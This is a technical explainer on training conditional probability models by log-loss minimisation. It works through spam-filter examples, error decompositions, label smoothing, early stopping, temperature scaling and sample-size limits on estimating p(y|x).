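# Learning conditional distributions by empirical risk minimisation, and where the fit is poor

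## What training on log loss estimates

A conditional probability model takes an input x and returns a probability for each possible output y. Spam filters, medical risk scores, rain forecasts and language models all have this form. The usual way to train one is to collect pairs of inputs and outputs and choose the model that gives the recorded outputs the highest joint probability. This method is called maximum likelihood. It is a case of empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which means choosing the model with the lowest average loss on the data.

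For the spam filter, the input x is the text of a message, and y is 1 if the recipient marks the message as spam and 0 if not. The input distribution, p(x), describes how often each message turns up. A shop's newsletter may reach thousands of people, and a forged letter from a bank only a few. The conditional distribution, p(y|x), describes what recipients do with a given message. If 70% of recipients mark the newsletter as spam, then p(1|x) = 0.70, and the text alone does not determine what the next recipient will do. The model's estimate of p(y|x) is q(y|x).

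The standard statement of the problem comes from Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*. He assumes a generator that draws inputs independently from a fixed but unknown P(x), a "supervisor" that answers each input with an output drawn from a fixed but unknown P(y|x), and a learning machine, by which he means a set of functions to choose from. The risk of a function is its expected loss over both draws. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows the distributions, so Vapnik replaces it with the empirical risk, the average loss on the n recorded pairs:

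R(q) = E[ loss(q, x, y) ], with x drawn from p(x) and y from p(y|x)

R̂(q) = (1/n) Σᵢ loss(q, xᵢ, yᵢ)

ERM relies on the assumption, which can fail, that the function with the lowest R̂ also has an R close to the lowest available. According to Vapnik, this assumption holds as n grows if and only if R̂ approaches R for all functions in the set at once. Convergence for each function separately is not enough, because minimisation selects whichever function looks best on the particular sample.

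### Why the loss is a logarithm

If a model assigns probability q(y|x) to output y given input x, its log loss on the pair (x, y) is −ln q(y|x), measured in nats. The loss is 0.357 nats when the model assigns the observed output a probability of 0.70 and 2.303 nats when it assigns 0.10, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

Forecasters worked out the case for log loss well before machine learning adopted it. A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast and the outcome that followed. It is strictly proper if someone who believes that outcomes follow the distribution p gets the best expected score only by announcing p. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the logarithmic score to Good (1952). Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, begin the history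 of scoring rules with Brier's 1950 squared-error score for yes-or-no events and credit McCarthy (1956) with the first clear statement of propriety.

Some plausible scores lack this property. One is the linear score, which rewards the forecaster with the probability placed on whatever happened, without taking the logarithm. For the newsletter, announcing q earns 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q on average. This is highest at q = 1, so the score rewards claiming certainty about a 70% event. Gneiting and Raftery list the linear score as improper "despite its intuitive appeal". Classification accuracy fails more mildly. It counts only whether the output forecast as more likely occurred, so forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 score the same on the newsletter, and maximising accuracy cannot recover the 0.70.

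### Entropy plus KL divergence

What log loss estimates follows from a few lines of algebra. With finitely many inputs and outputs (integrals replace the sums otherwise), the risk is

R(q) = Σₓ p(x) Σᵧ p(y|x) [ −ln q(y|x) ].

Now split the logarithm by adding and subtracting ln p(y|x):

−ln q(y|x) = −ln p(y|x) + ln [ p(y|x) / q(y|x) ].

Putting this back into the sum gives two terms:

R(q) = Σₓ p(x) Σᵧ p(y|x) [ −ln p(y|x) ] + Σₓ p(x) Σᵧ p(y|x) ln [ p(y|x) / q(y|x) ].

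The left-hand term is the conditional entropy of y given x. It does not contain q, so no choice of model changes it. In the right-hand term, the inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p(y|x) to q(y|x), the extra log loss one pays on average at input x for predicting with q when outputs follow p. In short,

R(q) = H(y|x) + average over p(x) of KL( p(y|x) ‖ q(y|x) ).

KL divergence is never negative. For any positive t, ln t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = q(y|x)/p(y|x) and summing over the outputs with positive probability under p gives −KL = Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ (q − p) ≤ 0, and equality requires q = p for every output. So a model has the lowest possible risk if and only if it matches p(y|x) at every input with p(x) > 0.

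Where p(x) = 0, q may be anything, because the KL divergence at that input is multiplied by zero in the average. Waghmare and Ziegel give the general theorem that the true conditionals minimise the expected value of a strictly proper score, and that any other minimiser agrees with them except on a set of inputs of probability zero. The converse also holds, since only strictly proper scores have this property for every possible pair of x and y. With continuous inputs, every single point has probability zero, so the guarantee applies to regions. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) also treats conditional distributions on events of probability zero as arbitrary in its information-theory preliminaries.

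The average KL divergence equals the KL divergence between the joint distributions p(x)p(y|x) and p(x)q(y|x), because the factor p(x) cancels in their ratio. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, use this cancellation for a model that estimates whether two inputs form a matching pair, and conclude that a small excess log loss forces the candidate's joint distribution to be close to the true one. A small excess log loss guarantees much less about any one input. If the excess risk is ε, it follows only that the KL divergence at a particular input x₀ is at most ε/p(x₀), which is a large bound when x₀ is rare.

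### Two inputs, one average

Suppose there are only two possible inputs. Input A, a newsletter, has probability 0.99 and p(1|A) = 0.70. Input B, a forged bank letter, has probability 0.01 and p(1|B) = 0.90. The conditional entropy is 0.99 × 0.6109 + 0.01 × 0.3251 = 0.6080 nats, and no model can have a lower expected log loss.

A model that is exact on A but gives spam a probability of 0.10 on B has a KL divergence on B of 0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9) = 1.758 nats. Weighted by 0.01, this adds 0.0176 to the average loss. A model that is exact on B but gives spam a probability of 0.61 on A has a KL divergence on A of 0.7 ln(0.7/0.61) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.39) = 0.0176 nats, which adds 0.0174 after weighting.

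| Model | Output on A | Output on B | KL on A | KL on B | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True conditional | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.6080 |
| Wrong on B | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.758 | 0.6256 |
| Wrong on A | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.0176 | 0 | 0.6255 |
| Same output for both | 0.702 | 0.702 | 0.00001 | 0.114 | 0.6092 |

The two faulty models have nearly equal averages in the last column, although one is nine points off on a common message and the other has the prediction for the forged letter backwards. The average may well be the right summary for someone reading newsletters, but the bank's fraud department would want the column for B.

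Which of the two counts as better depends on the score. Under Brier's squared error, the excess at each input is (p − q)², so the error on B adds 0.01 × 0.64 = 0.0064 and the error on A adds 0.99 × 0.0081 = 0.0080, which reverses the order. Waghmare and Ziegel make the general point that proper scores all rank the truth first but can rank imperfect models differently, even with unlimited data.

The weighting by p(x) does no harm by itself. If the model can set its outputs on A and B separately, it can get B right without doing worse on A, and the model that gets both right has the lowest risk. The weights matter when something prevents this, which can happen in three ways.

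### Where the remaining error comes from

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the excess risk by inserting two intermediate models between the truth and the one that training returns. Let q_F be the model with the lowest risk in the chosen family, q_n the one with the lowest empirical risk on the sample, and q̃ the one at which the optimiser actually stopped. Then

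R(q̃) − R(p) = [ R(q_F) − R(p) ] + [ R(q_n) − R(q_F) ] + [ R(q̃) − R(q_n) ].

Bottou and Bousquet average each bracket over training samples and call the results approximation, estimation and optimisation error. Under log loss, R(p) is the conditional entropy, so the three errors add up to the average KL divergence.

Approximation error is the excess loss caused by a limited model family, and more data will not remove it. The model in the last row of the table must give every message the same probability. Its best choice is 0.702, the overall rate of spam, which leaves its expected loss 0.0012 nats above the lowest possible. Almost all of that excess comes from B, because most messages are outside B and the best single probability is close to their spam rate.

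Estimation error comes from the finite sample. Mourtada and Gaïffas (2020), in *An improper estimator with optimal excess risk in misspecified density estimation*, recall the classical result for maximum likelihood that when a smooth family with d parameters contains the truth, the expected excess risk is about d/(2n) for large n. Setting A and B separately takes two parameters, so at 100,000 pairs the excess is about 0.00001 nats, far less than the loss added by using the one-number model. Each parameter contributes half of this excess, but B supplies only 1% of the pairs, so its KL divergence is about 99 times A's. If the family does not contain the truth, d is replaced by a quantity that depends on the data distribution and, as Mourtada and Gaïffas show for logistic regression, can be very much larger. The d/(2n) result also holds only for large samples, so it gives no guarantee for a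 flexible network that has memorised its labels, which the next section covers.

Optimisation error is what remains because the algorithm stopped short of the minimum on the training data. It too affects the rare input more. If a two-parameter model starts at 0.5 on both messages and is trained by gradient descent on the log-odds, the slope for each input is p(x) times the gap between q and p. This is 0.198 for A and 0.004 for B, so A's estimate initially moves about fifty times as fast, although B's has further to go. If training stops early, the estimate for the newsletter (A) is nearly right while the estimate for the forged letter (B) is still close to 0.5.

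The three errors pull against each other. Bottou and Bousquet tabulate the usual pattern: a larger family lowers approximation error and raises estimation error, more examples lower estimation error, and a looser stopping tolerance raises optimisation error but saves computing time. When time is the scarce resource, they argue, it can pay to optimise sloppily and use the time saved on more examples, because the empirical risk is only an approximation to begin with. (I would add one wrinkle on their definition: the third bracket can be negative, since a model short of the training minimum sometimes has the lower true risk.)

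Jiao and colleagues apply the same scheme to neural networks, but they measure optimisation error on the training loss and statistical error as the largest gap between R and R̂ over the family. This turns the equation into an upper bound in which the gap is counted twice. They also point out that many analyses assume the optimisation error is zero. Guarantees from those analyses cover the exact minimiser of the training loss and may not carry over to a network whose training stopped after a fixed budget.

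### Next-token prediction is the same objective

The scheme applies unchanged to language models. The input x is the preceding text, the output y is the next token (a word or fragment of one), and q(y|x) is the model's distribution over the vocabulary. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) likewise describes the task as mapping a prefix to a conditional distribution, and *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) describes pre-training as supervised learning that maximises the log-likelihood of the actual next token given its context.

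The probability of a whole text is the product of the conditional probabilities of its tokens, so its log loss is the sum of the losses at each position. KL divergence splits up in the same way. As *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) writes it, the divergence between the true distribution over texts and the model's is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₜ average over true prefixes x of KL( p(next token|x) ‖ q(next token|x) ),

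with one term for each position t. *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) and *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) both prove the matching statement for the loss, which equals this divergence plus the entropy of the text distribution. It is the decomposition from above, summed over positions.

The prefixes in the average come from the training corpus, so p(x) is the distribution of text that people wrote. A model-generated prefix may have almost no probability under p(x), which is a case of covariate shift, covered in a later section. Unlike in Vapnik's setup, the pairs are not independent draws, because successive prefixes from one document overlap almost entirely. The identity for the expected loss still holds, but the token count overstates how much independent evidence the corpus contains. There is also approximation error. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization*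 considers models that see only the last w tokens, and such a model cannot match p(y|x) where the next token depends on earlier text.

### Three things called ambiguity

The literature uses "ambiguity" for three unrelated things, and the remedies in later sections make sense only if one keeps them apart.

An input is ambiguous when p(y|x) itself is spread out. For example, the newsletter's recipients are split 70 to 30, so even a perfect model has an average loss of 0.611 nats on it. More pairs of the same kind would make the estimate of 0.70 more precise but would not reduce the spread. A more detailed input might reduce it. If x also recorded whether the recipient had ever bought anything from the shop, the split could well be more uneven within each group.

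A problem is underspecified when several models fit the data equally well but disagree on other inputs. Telgarsky, Dudík and Schapire (2015) give an example in *Convex Risk Minimization and Conditional Probability Estimation*. The inputs are points in a square, and all the probability lies in two well-separated rectangles, one where the label is certainly positive and one where it is certainly negative. Many straight lines separate the two. Scaling up the weights for any of these lines brings the logistic loss as close to zero as one likes, so two runs of logistic regression may end with different probabilities in the gap between the rectangles. Telgarsky and colleagues prove that all such runs converge to a single conditional model, but they measure convergence by an average over the data distribution, which gives the gap no weight. In this example, the ambiguity affects only inputs that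 never occur. With a finite sample, it also affects inputs that do occur, because the empirical risk puts zero weight on every input missing from the sample, including ones that will turn up later.

In robust optimisation, an ambiguity set is a set of distributions that the analyst considers possible given the data. The analyst picks the model with the lowest worst-case loss over that set. Suppose the records hold twenty forged bank letters, of which recipients marked eighteen as spam. A cautious analyst might allow every value of p(1|B) from 0.70 to 0.97 and train against the least favourable one. The analyst decides how wide to make the set, and its width has little to do with how divided recipients are. After 100,000 newsletters, the set for A can be very narrow even though recipients are more divided about A than about B. A message that everyone would mark as spam still warrants a wide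 set if it has been seen only twice.

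## Choosing the output family and the smoothing

### Modelling the label or the whole pair

A spam filter needs only q(y|x), but one can also fit a joint model q(x, y), which assigns a probability to every message together with its label. Dividing q(x, y) by its sum over both labels then gives q(y|x). The log loss of a joint model has two parts:

−ln q(x, y) = −ln q(x) − ln q(y|x).

An imperfect joint model has to trade accuracy on the text against accuracy on the label, and the label contributes little to the total loss. A model that spreads its probability evenly over C labels has a log loss of ln C on the label, so perfect labelling can improve on it by at most ln C nats, which is 0.693 nats for spam against not spam. If the log loss on a message's text is 800 nats, modelling the wording 0.1% better reduces the loss by 0.8 nats, more than the model could gain from perfect labelling.

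Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) made this argument about images in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*. With ten classes, the label carries at most 2.303 nats of information, while the log loss of an image is thousands of nats. They trained flow models (neural networks built from invertible steps, which make the likelihood exactly computable) on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. One version used the joint likelihood alone, another added a separate classification loss, and a third changed the network so that the class affected more of its internal variables.

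| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Log loss per colour value (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Joint likelihood alone | 56.8% | 2.41 |
| With a classification loss | 83.2% | 2.45 |
| With the modified network | 84.0% | 2.45 |

The model with the best likelihood was by far the worst classifier. The extra 0.04 nats per value adds up to roughly 130 nats over the 3,072 colour values of an image, while the label can contribute only 2.3. The likelihood is also a poor guide to whether a label is right. With ten classes, a model gives the correct one a probability of 0.99999 if its log-likelihood is only about 13.8 nats higher than each of the others. (Fetaya and colleagues give "about 6", which is the base-ten figure.) Likelihoods vary between ordinary images by far more than that, so a photograph paired with the wrong label does not stand out as improbable.

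A joint model is worth the extra work when unlabelled inputs are plentiful or when p(x) itself is of interest. Otherwise it is better to fit p(y|x) directly, so that the loss measures only how well the model predicts the label.

### Outputs that are numbers

The choice of output family matters when y is continuous, because the model then has to output a density, and most densities are too detailed for a network to output in full. With only a few classes, the choice hardly arises, because the network's last layer can express any set of positive probabilities.

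Many regression models avoid choosing an output family by minimising squared error, for which the best prediction is always the conditional mean. Suppose that at some x the output is +1 or −1 equally often. Predicting c then gives an average squared error of ½(1 − c)² + ½(1 + c)² = 1 + c², so the best prediction is 0, a value that never occurs. Rupprecht, Laina and colleagues (2017), in *Learning in an Uncertain World*, point out that the mean of two well-separated groups falls where the density is low, and that image predictors which average over several possible futures produce blurry images.

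Squared error is itself a log loss, for the family of Gaussians with one fixed variance: −ln q(y|x) is then (y − μ)²/(2σ²) plus a constant, where μ is the predicted mean. Freeing the variance does not help with two separate groups. Let the outputs be +1 or −1 plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1. The best single Gaussian has mean 0, variance 1.01 and a log loss of 1.42 nats, and its density peaks at 0. A model with one narrow Gaussian at each value reaches −0.19 nats. (The log loss of a density can be negative, because densities can exceed 1.)

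A mixture density network outputs such a combination for every input:

q(y|x) = Σₖ πₖ(x) · N(y; μₖ(x), σₖ²(x)),

where the weights πₖ(x) are positive and add up to 1. It gives a full conditional density, so one can train and score it on log loss. It also needs a lower limit on the widths, since a component that sits exactly on one training output makes the loss fall without end as its width shrinks. Rupprecht and colleagues report that mixture density networks can be difficult to train when y has many dimensions, because the Gaussians become numerically unstable.

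Their alternative, multiple-hypothesis prediction, outputs M points and counts the loss only for the point closest to the recorded output. Each point then moves to the mean of the outputs nearest to it. With two points, the example above gives +1 and −1. In tests on human pose, the points spread out further for joints hidden from the camera than for visible ones, so the spread is a rough measure of uncertainty. But the method doesn't estimate how likely each output is, so a 90 to 10 split between +1 and −1 gives the same two points as an even split.

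The training procedure also adds a bias. Rupprecht and colleagues give the closest point a weight of 0.95 and share the remaining 0.05 among the others, so that badly placed points still move. When the two outputs are equally common, the points settle at +0.90 and −0.90. With a 90 to 10 split, the point for the common output settles at +0.99 and the point for the rare one at only −0.36, because the common output, even at a weight of 0.05, pulls on the rare output's point about half as strongly as the rare output does at 0.95. For rare outputs, the method can therefore predict values that never occur, which it was designed to avoid.

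### A Gaussian with a learned variance

The most common compromise is a single Gaussian whose mean and variance both depend on x. Its log loss, apart from a constant, is

½ ln σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²).

The derivative of the Gaussian negative log-likelihood with respect to the mean is (μ − y)/σ², so a residual at predicted variance 1 has one hundredth of the weight it would have at variance 0.01. This is sensible if the variance reflects real noise, since noisy outputs carry less information about the mean. Early in training, however, the predicted variance mostly reflects how badly the model fits. Setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero shows that the variance settles at the mean squared residual, whether the residuals come from noise or from a poor fit.

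Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, fitted a network to a sine wave of height 0.4 with noise of standard deviation 0.01, an easy regression task. Training with squared error reached the best fit in 100,000 updates, but training with Gaussian log loss had not reached it after 10 million. With log loss, the network fitted part of the wave, and its predicted variance there shrank towards 0.0001. Elsewhere it predicted a nearly flat line and treated the wave as noise with a variance of about 0.08. A residual in the well-fitted part then had about 800 times the weight of an equal residual in the badly fitted part, which left almost no gradient to improve the flat line.

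The true mean still minimises the loss, so this is an optimisation error in Bottou and Bousquet's terms. As a remedy, Seitzer and colleagues propose beta-NLL, which multiplies the loss on each pair by σ^(2β) and treats that factor as a constant when taking derivatives. The gradient for the mean becomes (μ − y)/σ^(2−2β). At β = 0 this is ordinary log loss, and at β = 1 the mean is trained exactly as under squared error while the model still estimates a variance. They recommend β = 0.5, which they found generally gave the best balance between accurate means and good log loss. At that value, the hundredfold difference in weight between variances of 1 and 0.01 drops to tenfold.

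When the family is too small to fit everything, the correction's β determines which inputs the model fits well, and a high β wastes capacity on outputs that are just noisy. Seitzer and colleagues accept that no setting suits every task. On data about sliding objects, though, the points that training with the ordinary log loss had treated as noise were those where objects interacted, which were the most important to predict. The reweighted loss no longer measures the quality of the model, so the ordinary log loss is still the one to monitor during training.

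### What happens without any restriction

Suppose the shop puts each customer's name in its newsletter, so that no two texts are the same. A family that can set q(y|x) separately for every text reaches an empirical risk of zero by giving each recorded label a probability of 1. The model then predicts spam with certainty for 70% of the newsletters and not spam with certainty for the other 30%. If a second person receives one of these texts, their verdict differs from the recorded one with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, so the expected log loss is infinite. Even a model that gives each recorded label a probability of 0.99 has an expected loss of 1.94 nats, compared with 0.611 for the true conditional and 0.693 for a model that always gives both labels a probability of 0.5.

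The training data doesn't reveal the error, because each text has only one label. The fit can be just as poor for numerical outputs. If the mean passes through every training output, the variance can shrink to zero, which makes the log loss fall without limit.

Logistic regression is far more restricted, since it computes the log-odds as a weighted sum of features, but it can memorise too. If some set of weights puts every training example on the correct side of the decision boundary, as in Telgarsky and colleagues' two-rectangle example, scaling those weights up always lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimise it. The labels in that example were certain, but memorising is harmful when the labels are noisy and the data are separable only because there are so many features.

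Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*. The true p(y|x) is logistic and noisy, but there are at least as many features as examples, so some weight vector almost surely fits every label. Gradient descent then increases the length of the weight vector without limit, while its direction converges to the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. They prove that the expected log loss goes to infinity as training continues. The average squared difference between q(1|x) and p(1|x) stays above a positive constant, even though the model family contains the true distribution.

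### Added counts and smoothed labels

The oldest remedy is to add one to every count. If an input has n recorded labels, of which N(y) are y, and there are d possible labels, the estimate is

q(y|x) = (N(y) + 1)/(n + d).

For the twenty forged bank letters, eighteen of them marked as spam, add-one smoothing gives a spam probability of 19/22 = 0.864, where the raw frequency is 0.90. A message that two people have received and both marked as spam gets 0.75 rather than 1. Mourtada and Gaïffas show that the expected log loss of raw frequencies is infinite unless only one label ever occurs, because a possible label may always be missing from the sample. With add-one counts, the expected excess log loss is at most ln((n + d)/(n + 1)) for n observations and d labels, which is 0.29 nats for the message seen twice and 0.05 for the bank letter.

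The estimate is biased because it is a weighted average of the observed frequency, with weight n/(n + d), and the uniform distribution, with weight d/(n + d). The uniform part soon fades as n grows if there are two labels, but not if there is a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. If a prefix appeared 100 times and the same token followed it every time, that token would get a probability of only 101/50,100, or about 0.002. The counterpart for Gaussians with known variance is to predict with the sample mean but widen the variance by a factor of 1 + 1/n. Mourtada and Gaïffas prove that no other method has a lower worst-case excess loss relative to that family.

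Neural networks keep no counts, so label smoothing applies the uniform share to the training targets. Szegedy and colleagues introduced it for image classifiers in 2016. With K classes and strength α, the recorded class gets a target of 1 − α + α/K and every other class gets α/K. Averaging these targets over the labels that occur at x shows what the model learns if it fits them exactly:

q(y|x) = (1 − α) p(y|x) + α/K.

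With ten classes and label smoothing of strength 0.1, a true probability of 0.70 becomes 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.01 = 0.64, and a true probability of 1 becomes 0.91. This bias does not shrink with more data, as the bias of add-one counts does. On an input whose label is certain, it adds −ln 0.91 = 0.094 nats to the log loss. Inverting the formula recovers the true probabilities, but only where the model has learned the smoothed target.

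In return, smoothing keeps the weights finite. Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, analyse linear classifiers and a wider class of penalties on the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. A penalty gives each example a finite target, around which the logits cluster, whereas without one training drives them outwards indefinitely. For two classes and label smoothing of strength 0.1, the target probability is 0.95, a log-odds of 2.94. They find that the direction of the weights, and therefore the accuracy, hardly depends on the strength of the penalty, while the length of the weight vector depends on it heavily. Accuracy on held-out data is therefore a poor guide to the strength, because two settings with the same accuracy can give quite different probabilities. Held-out log loss will distinguish them.

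Recent work on language models evaluates label smoothing mainly by calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, find that instruction tuning makes open models overconfident on multiple-choice questions. Smoothing during fine-tuning reduced the calibration error with almost no change in accuracy. The benefit was clear for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model but much weaker for the 3- and 1-billion-parameter models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the smaller models' small hidden layers, which limit how confident a model with a large vocabulary can become. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) finds the same overconfidence after instruction tuning in every language tested, including languages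 unlikely to appear in the tuning data, and also tries label smoothing as a remedy.

These tests compare a few answer options, but generating text is harder for a smoothed model because the uniform share is spread over the whole vocabulary. A model that exactly matched its smoothed targets at strength 0.1 would draw an average of one token in ten uniformly at random from the vocabulary. The chance of generating 100 tokens without such a draw is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000.

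Smoothing can also damage the ordering of inputs by confidence. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trained image models with and without label smoothing and rejected the inputs on which each model was least confident. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, limiting errors to 1% of the accepted images meant rejecting almost every image if the model had been trained with label smoothing. The formula above would preserve the order if the fit were equally good everywhere, because it shrinks every probability by the same rule.

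Xia and colleagues trace the problem to the gradient. For the predicted class, smoothing lowers the average target by α(p − 1/K), where α is the smoothing strength, K is the number of classes and p is the true probability of that class. With α = 0.1 and ten classes, the reduction is 0.089 if the prediction is right 99% of the time, 0.04 if it is right half the time, and zero if it is right one time in ten. Smoothing therefore reduces confidence most where it was justified and barely reduces it for confident mistakes.

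Newer variants try to avoid penalising every prediction. Margin-based label smoothing, as *FedLAS* (2026) describes it, penalises a class only if its logit is more than a chosen margin below the highest logit. With a margin of 6, for example, the penalty does not affect a distribution if the most likely class is less than about 400 times as probable as the least likely, so a probability of 0.70 could stay at 0.70. *FedLAS* itself varies the strength for each example, within fixed limits, based on the model's features and logits.

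### Noisy and mixed inputs

Smoothing can also act on x. Vicinal risk minimisation replaces each training pair with a cloud of pairs around it, and in the simplest version one adds random noise to the input and keeps the label. For an unrestricted family, the minimiser of this new average is

q(1|x) = Σᵢ k(x − xᵢ) yᵢ / Σᵢ k(x − xᵢ),

where k is the density of the noise and yᵢ is 1 or 0. In words, the model reports the share of positive labels among nearby training inputs, with closer ones counting for more. This cures memorisation as long as the noise is wide enough for neighbouring clouds to overlap.

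Adding noise to the inputs blurs the fitted distribution. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly along a line and p(1|x) jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 at some point. The model then converges to 0.77 instead of 0.9 at one standard deviation of the noise past the jump. More data will not correct this unless one also narrows the noise. The method also assumes that a small change to x leaves p(y|x) roughly unchanged. This is plausible for slightly grainy photographs but much less so for text, where deleting the word "not" can reverse the meaning.

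Mixup, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2018, draws a random weight λ between 0 and 1 and trains on weighted averages of two examples, with input λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ and label λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ. This pushes the model towards probabilities that change linearly between examples. Halfway between a positive and a negative example, the target is 0.5, whether or not real inputs there are ambiguous. If inputs near 0 and near 2 are always negative and inputs near 1 are always positive, averaging a 0 and a 2 in equal parts produces a negative example at 1, which contradicts the data. Because mixup changes the labels as well as the inputs, some of its effect on confidence resembles that of label smoothing, and Xia and colleagues excluded it from their experiments to avoid confusing the two.

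### Early stopping and temperature scaling

One can also stop gradient descent before the weights grow too large, without changing the data or the loss. For the noisy, separable problems described above, Wu and colleagues prove that gradient descent with a well-chosen stopping time approaches the true p(y|x) as the sample grows. Their stopping time depends on the unknown true weights, so the theorem shows only that a good stopping time exists. In practice, one decides when to stop by monitoring the loss on held-out data.

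Stopping early biases the estimate towards the starting point, as with the forged letter whose estimate was still close to 0.5 when training stopped. If the weights start at zero, stopping early resembles penalising the squared length of the weight vector. When the strength of the penalty is 1 divided by the product of the step size and the number of steps, the two methods give weight vectors at most 45 degrees apart, with a ratio of lengths between 0.585 and 3.415. The match is loose, and Wu and colleagues construct a data set of two examples on which the distance between the two solutions grows without limit.

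Temperature scaling adjusts a model's predicted probabilities after training. It raises all the probabilities for an input to a power β, then rescales them to add up to 1. It uses the same β for every input, chosen to minimise log loss on held-out data (the temperature is 1/β). With two classes, this multiplies the log-odds by β, so at β = 0.5 a prediction of 0.99 becomes 0.91 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.60. The ranking of the classes doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same. The risk of overfitting is low because the method fits only one parameter. Guo and colleagues proposed it for neural networks in 2017.

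*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) splits the expected loss into calibration error, the part that the best possible remapping of the model's outputs would remove, and refinement error, the part that would remain. The two errors reach their minima at different times in training. Typically the model is already overconfident while it is still getting better at telling the classes apart, so stopping at the lowest held-out loss minimises neither error. The paper recommends computing the held-out loss after temperature scaling at every pass through the data and keeping the model with the lowest result.

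On three image data sets, this gave a lower test loss than stopping in the usual way and scaling afterwards. It also helped on most of the 65 larger data sets in a benchmark of tabular data, but the results on small or easy ones were noisy. Berta and colleagues also cite a 2021 finding, relevant to label smoothing, that changing the training loss can improve calibration measured before such scaling but not after it. Temperature scaling cannot fully undo label smoothing, because the β required depends on the true probability. With two classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, restoring a true probability of 0.70 takes β = 1.12, while restoring 0.99 takes β = 1.66.

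Temperature scaling does not replace early stopping. It corrects only the length of the weight vector, so it cannot change the error rate, and Wu and colleagues show that training to the end also makes the vector's direction worse. In one class of problems, any classifier that fits every training label has an excess error rate that falls no faster than 1/√(ln n), so halving this lower bound requires increasing the sample size from n to n⁴.

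Temperature scaling also cannot separate inputs to which the model gives the same prediction. The model that gave every message a spam probability of 0.702 has no calibration error, because 70.2% of all messages are spam, so its whole excess loss is refinement error. The model that was right about newsletters but gave forged bank letters 0.10 instead of 0.90 does distinguish the two kinds of message, so mapping 0.10 to 0.90 would correct it completely. Temperature scaling cannot do this, because it can raise 0.10 no higher than 0.5, and raising it also lowers the newsletters' correct 0.70 towards 0.5.

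## How much a finite sample reveals about each input

Smoothing, early stopping and a restricted model family all introduce assumptions about p(y|x). Without such assumptions, the only evidence about p(y|x) at a given x is the labels recorded for that x, so how much the sample reveals about it depends on how often x appears.

In one possible world, every message is ambiguous, with p(1|x) = 0.70. In another, recipients always agree, with 70% of messages certain to be marked as spam and 30% certain not to be, but nothing in the text shows which are which. If every message in the sample occurs once, both worlds produce 70% positive labels scattered at random, so no training method can distinguish them. A model that always predicts 0.70 has an expected log loss of 0.611 nats in both. In the first world, this loss is all entropy and the model is perfect, while in the second, the entropy is zero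 and the loss is all KL divergence. Held-out loss measures the sum of entropy and KL divergence, but not how much each contributes.

Repeated messages distinguish the two worlds, because two recipients of the same message disagree with probability 0.42 in the first world and never in the second. A sample of size n contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and if messages are spread evenly over M possibilities, each pair shares a message with probability 1/M. In a sample of 10,000 with a million possible messages, about 50 pairs share a message, and about 21 of those would disagree in the first world. With ten billion possible messages, the expected number of pairs that share a message is 0.005, so about 199 out of 200 samples of this size contain no repeat.

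### The n-squared threshold

Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, turn this counting argument into a theorem about confidence intervals for the conditional mean of an output between 0 and 1. For yes-or-no labels, the conditional mean is p(1|x). A 90% interval must contain the conditional mean at a new input with probability at least 0.90, averaged over the draw of the sample and the new input. The interval is distribution-free if this holds for every distribution of x and y.

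The answer depends on the effective support size, the smallest number of inputs that together have probability at least 1 − γ, for a chosen tolerance γ. It can be much smaller than the number of possible inputs. Twenty yes-or-no questions have 1,048,576 combinations of answers, but if 1,000 combinations cover 95% of respondents, the effective support size at γ = 0.05 is at most 1,000. Writing M for this size and 1 − α for the coverage, Lee and Barber prove that

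expected length ≥ ⅓ σ² (γ − α − β)^1.5 × min( M^(1/4)/n^(1/2), 1 ).

Here the variance of y given x is at least σ² at all but a fraction β of inputs, and γ must exceed α + β. The constants are small because σ² is at most 1/4, so the theorem is more informative about the scaling than about the actual length. For n = 10,000 and equally likely inputs, the last factor behaves as follows.

| Possible inputs | Expected coinciding pairs | M^(1/4)/n^(1/2), at most 1 |
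|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 5,000 | 0.10 |
| 1 million | 50 | 0.32 |
| 100 million | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 billion | 0.005 | 1 |

The interval can shrink as the sample grows only if M is well below n², which is where repeats start to appear in numbers.

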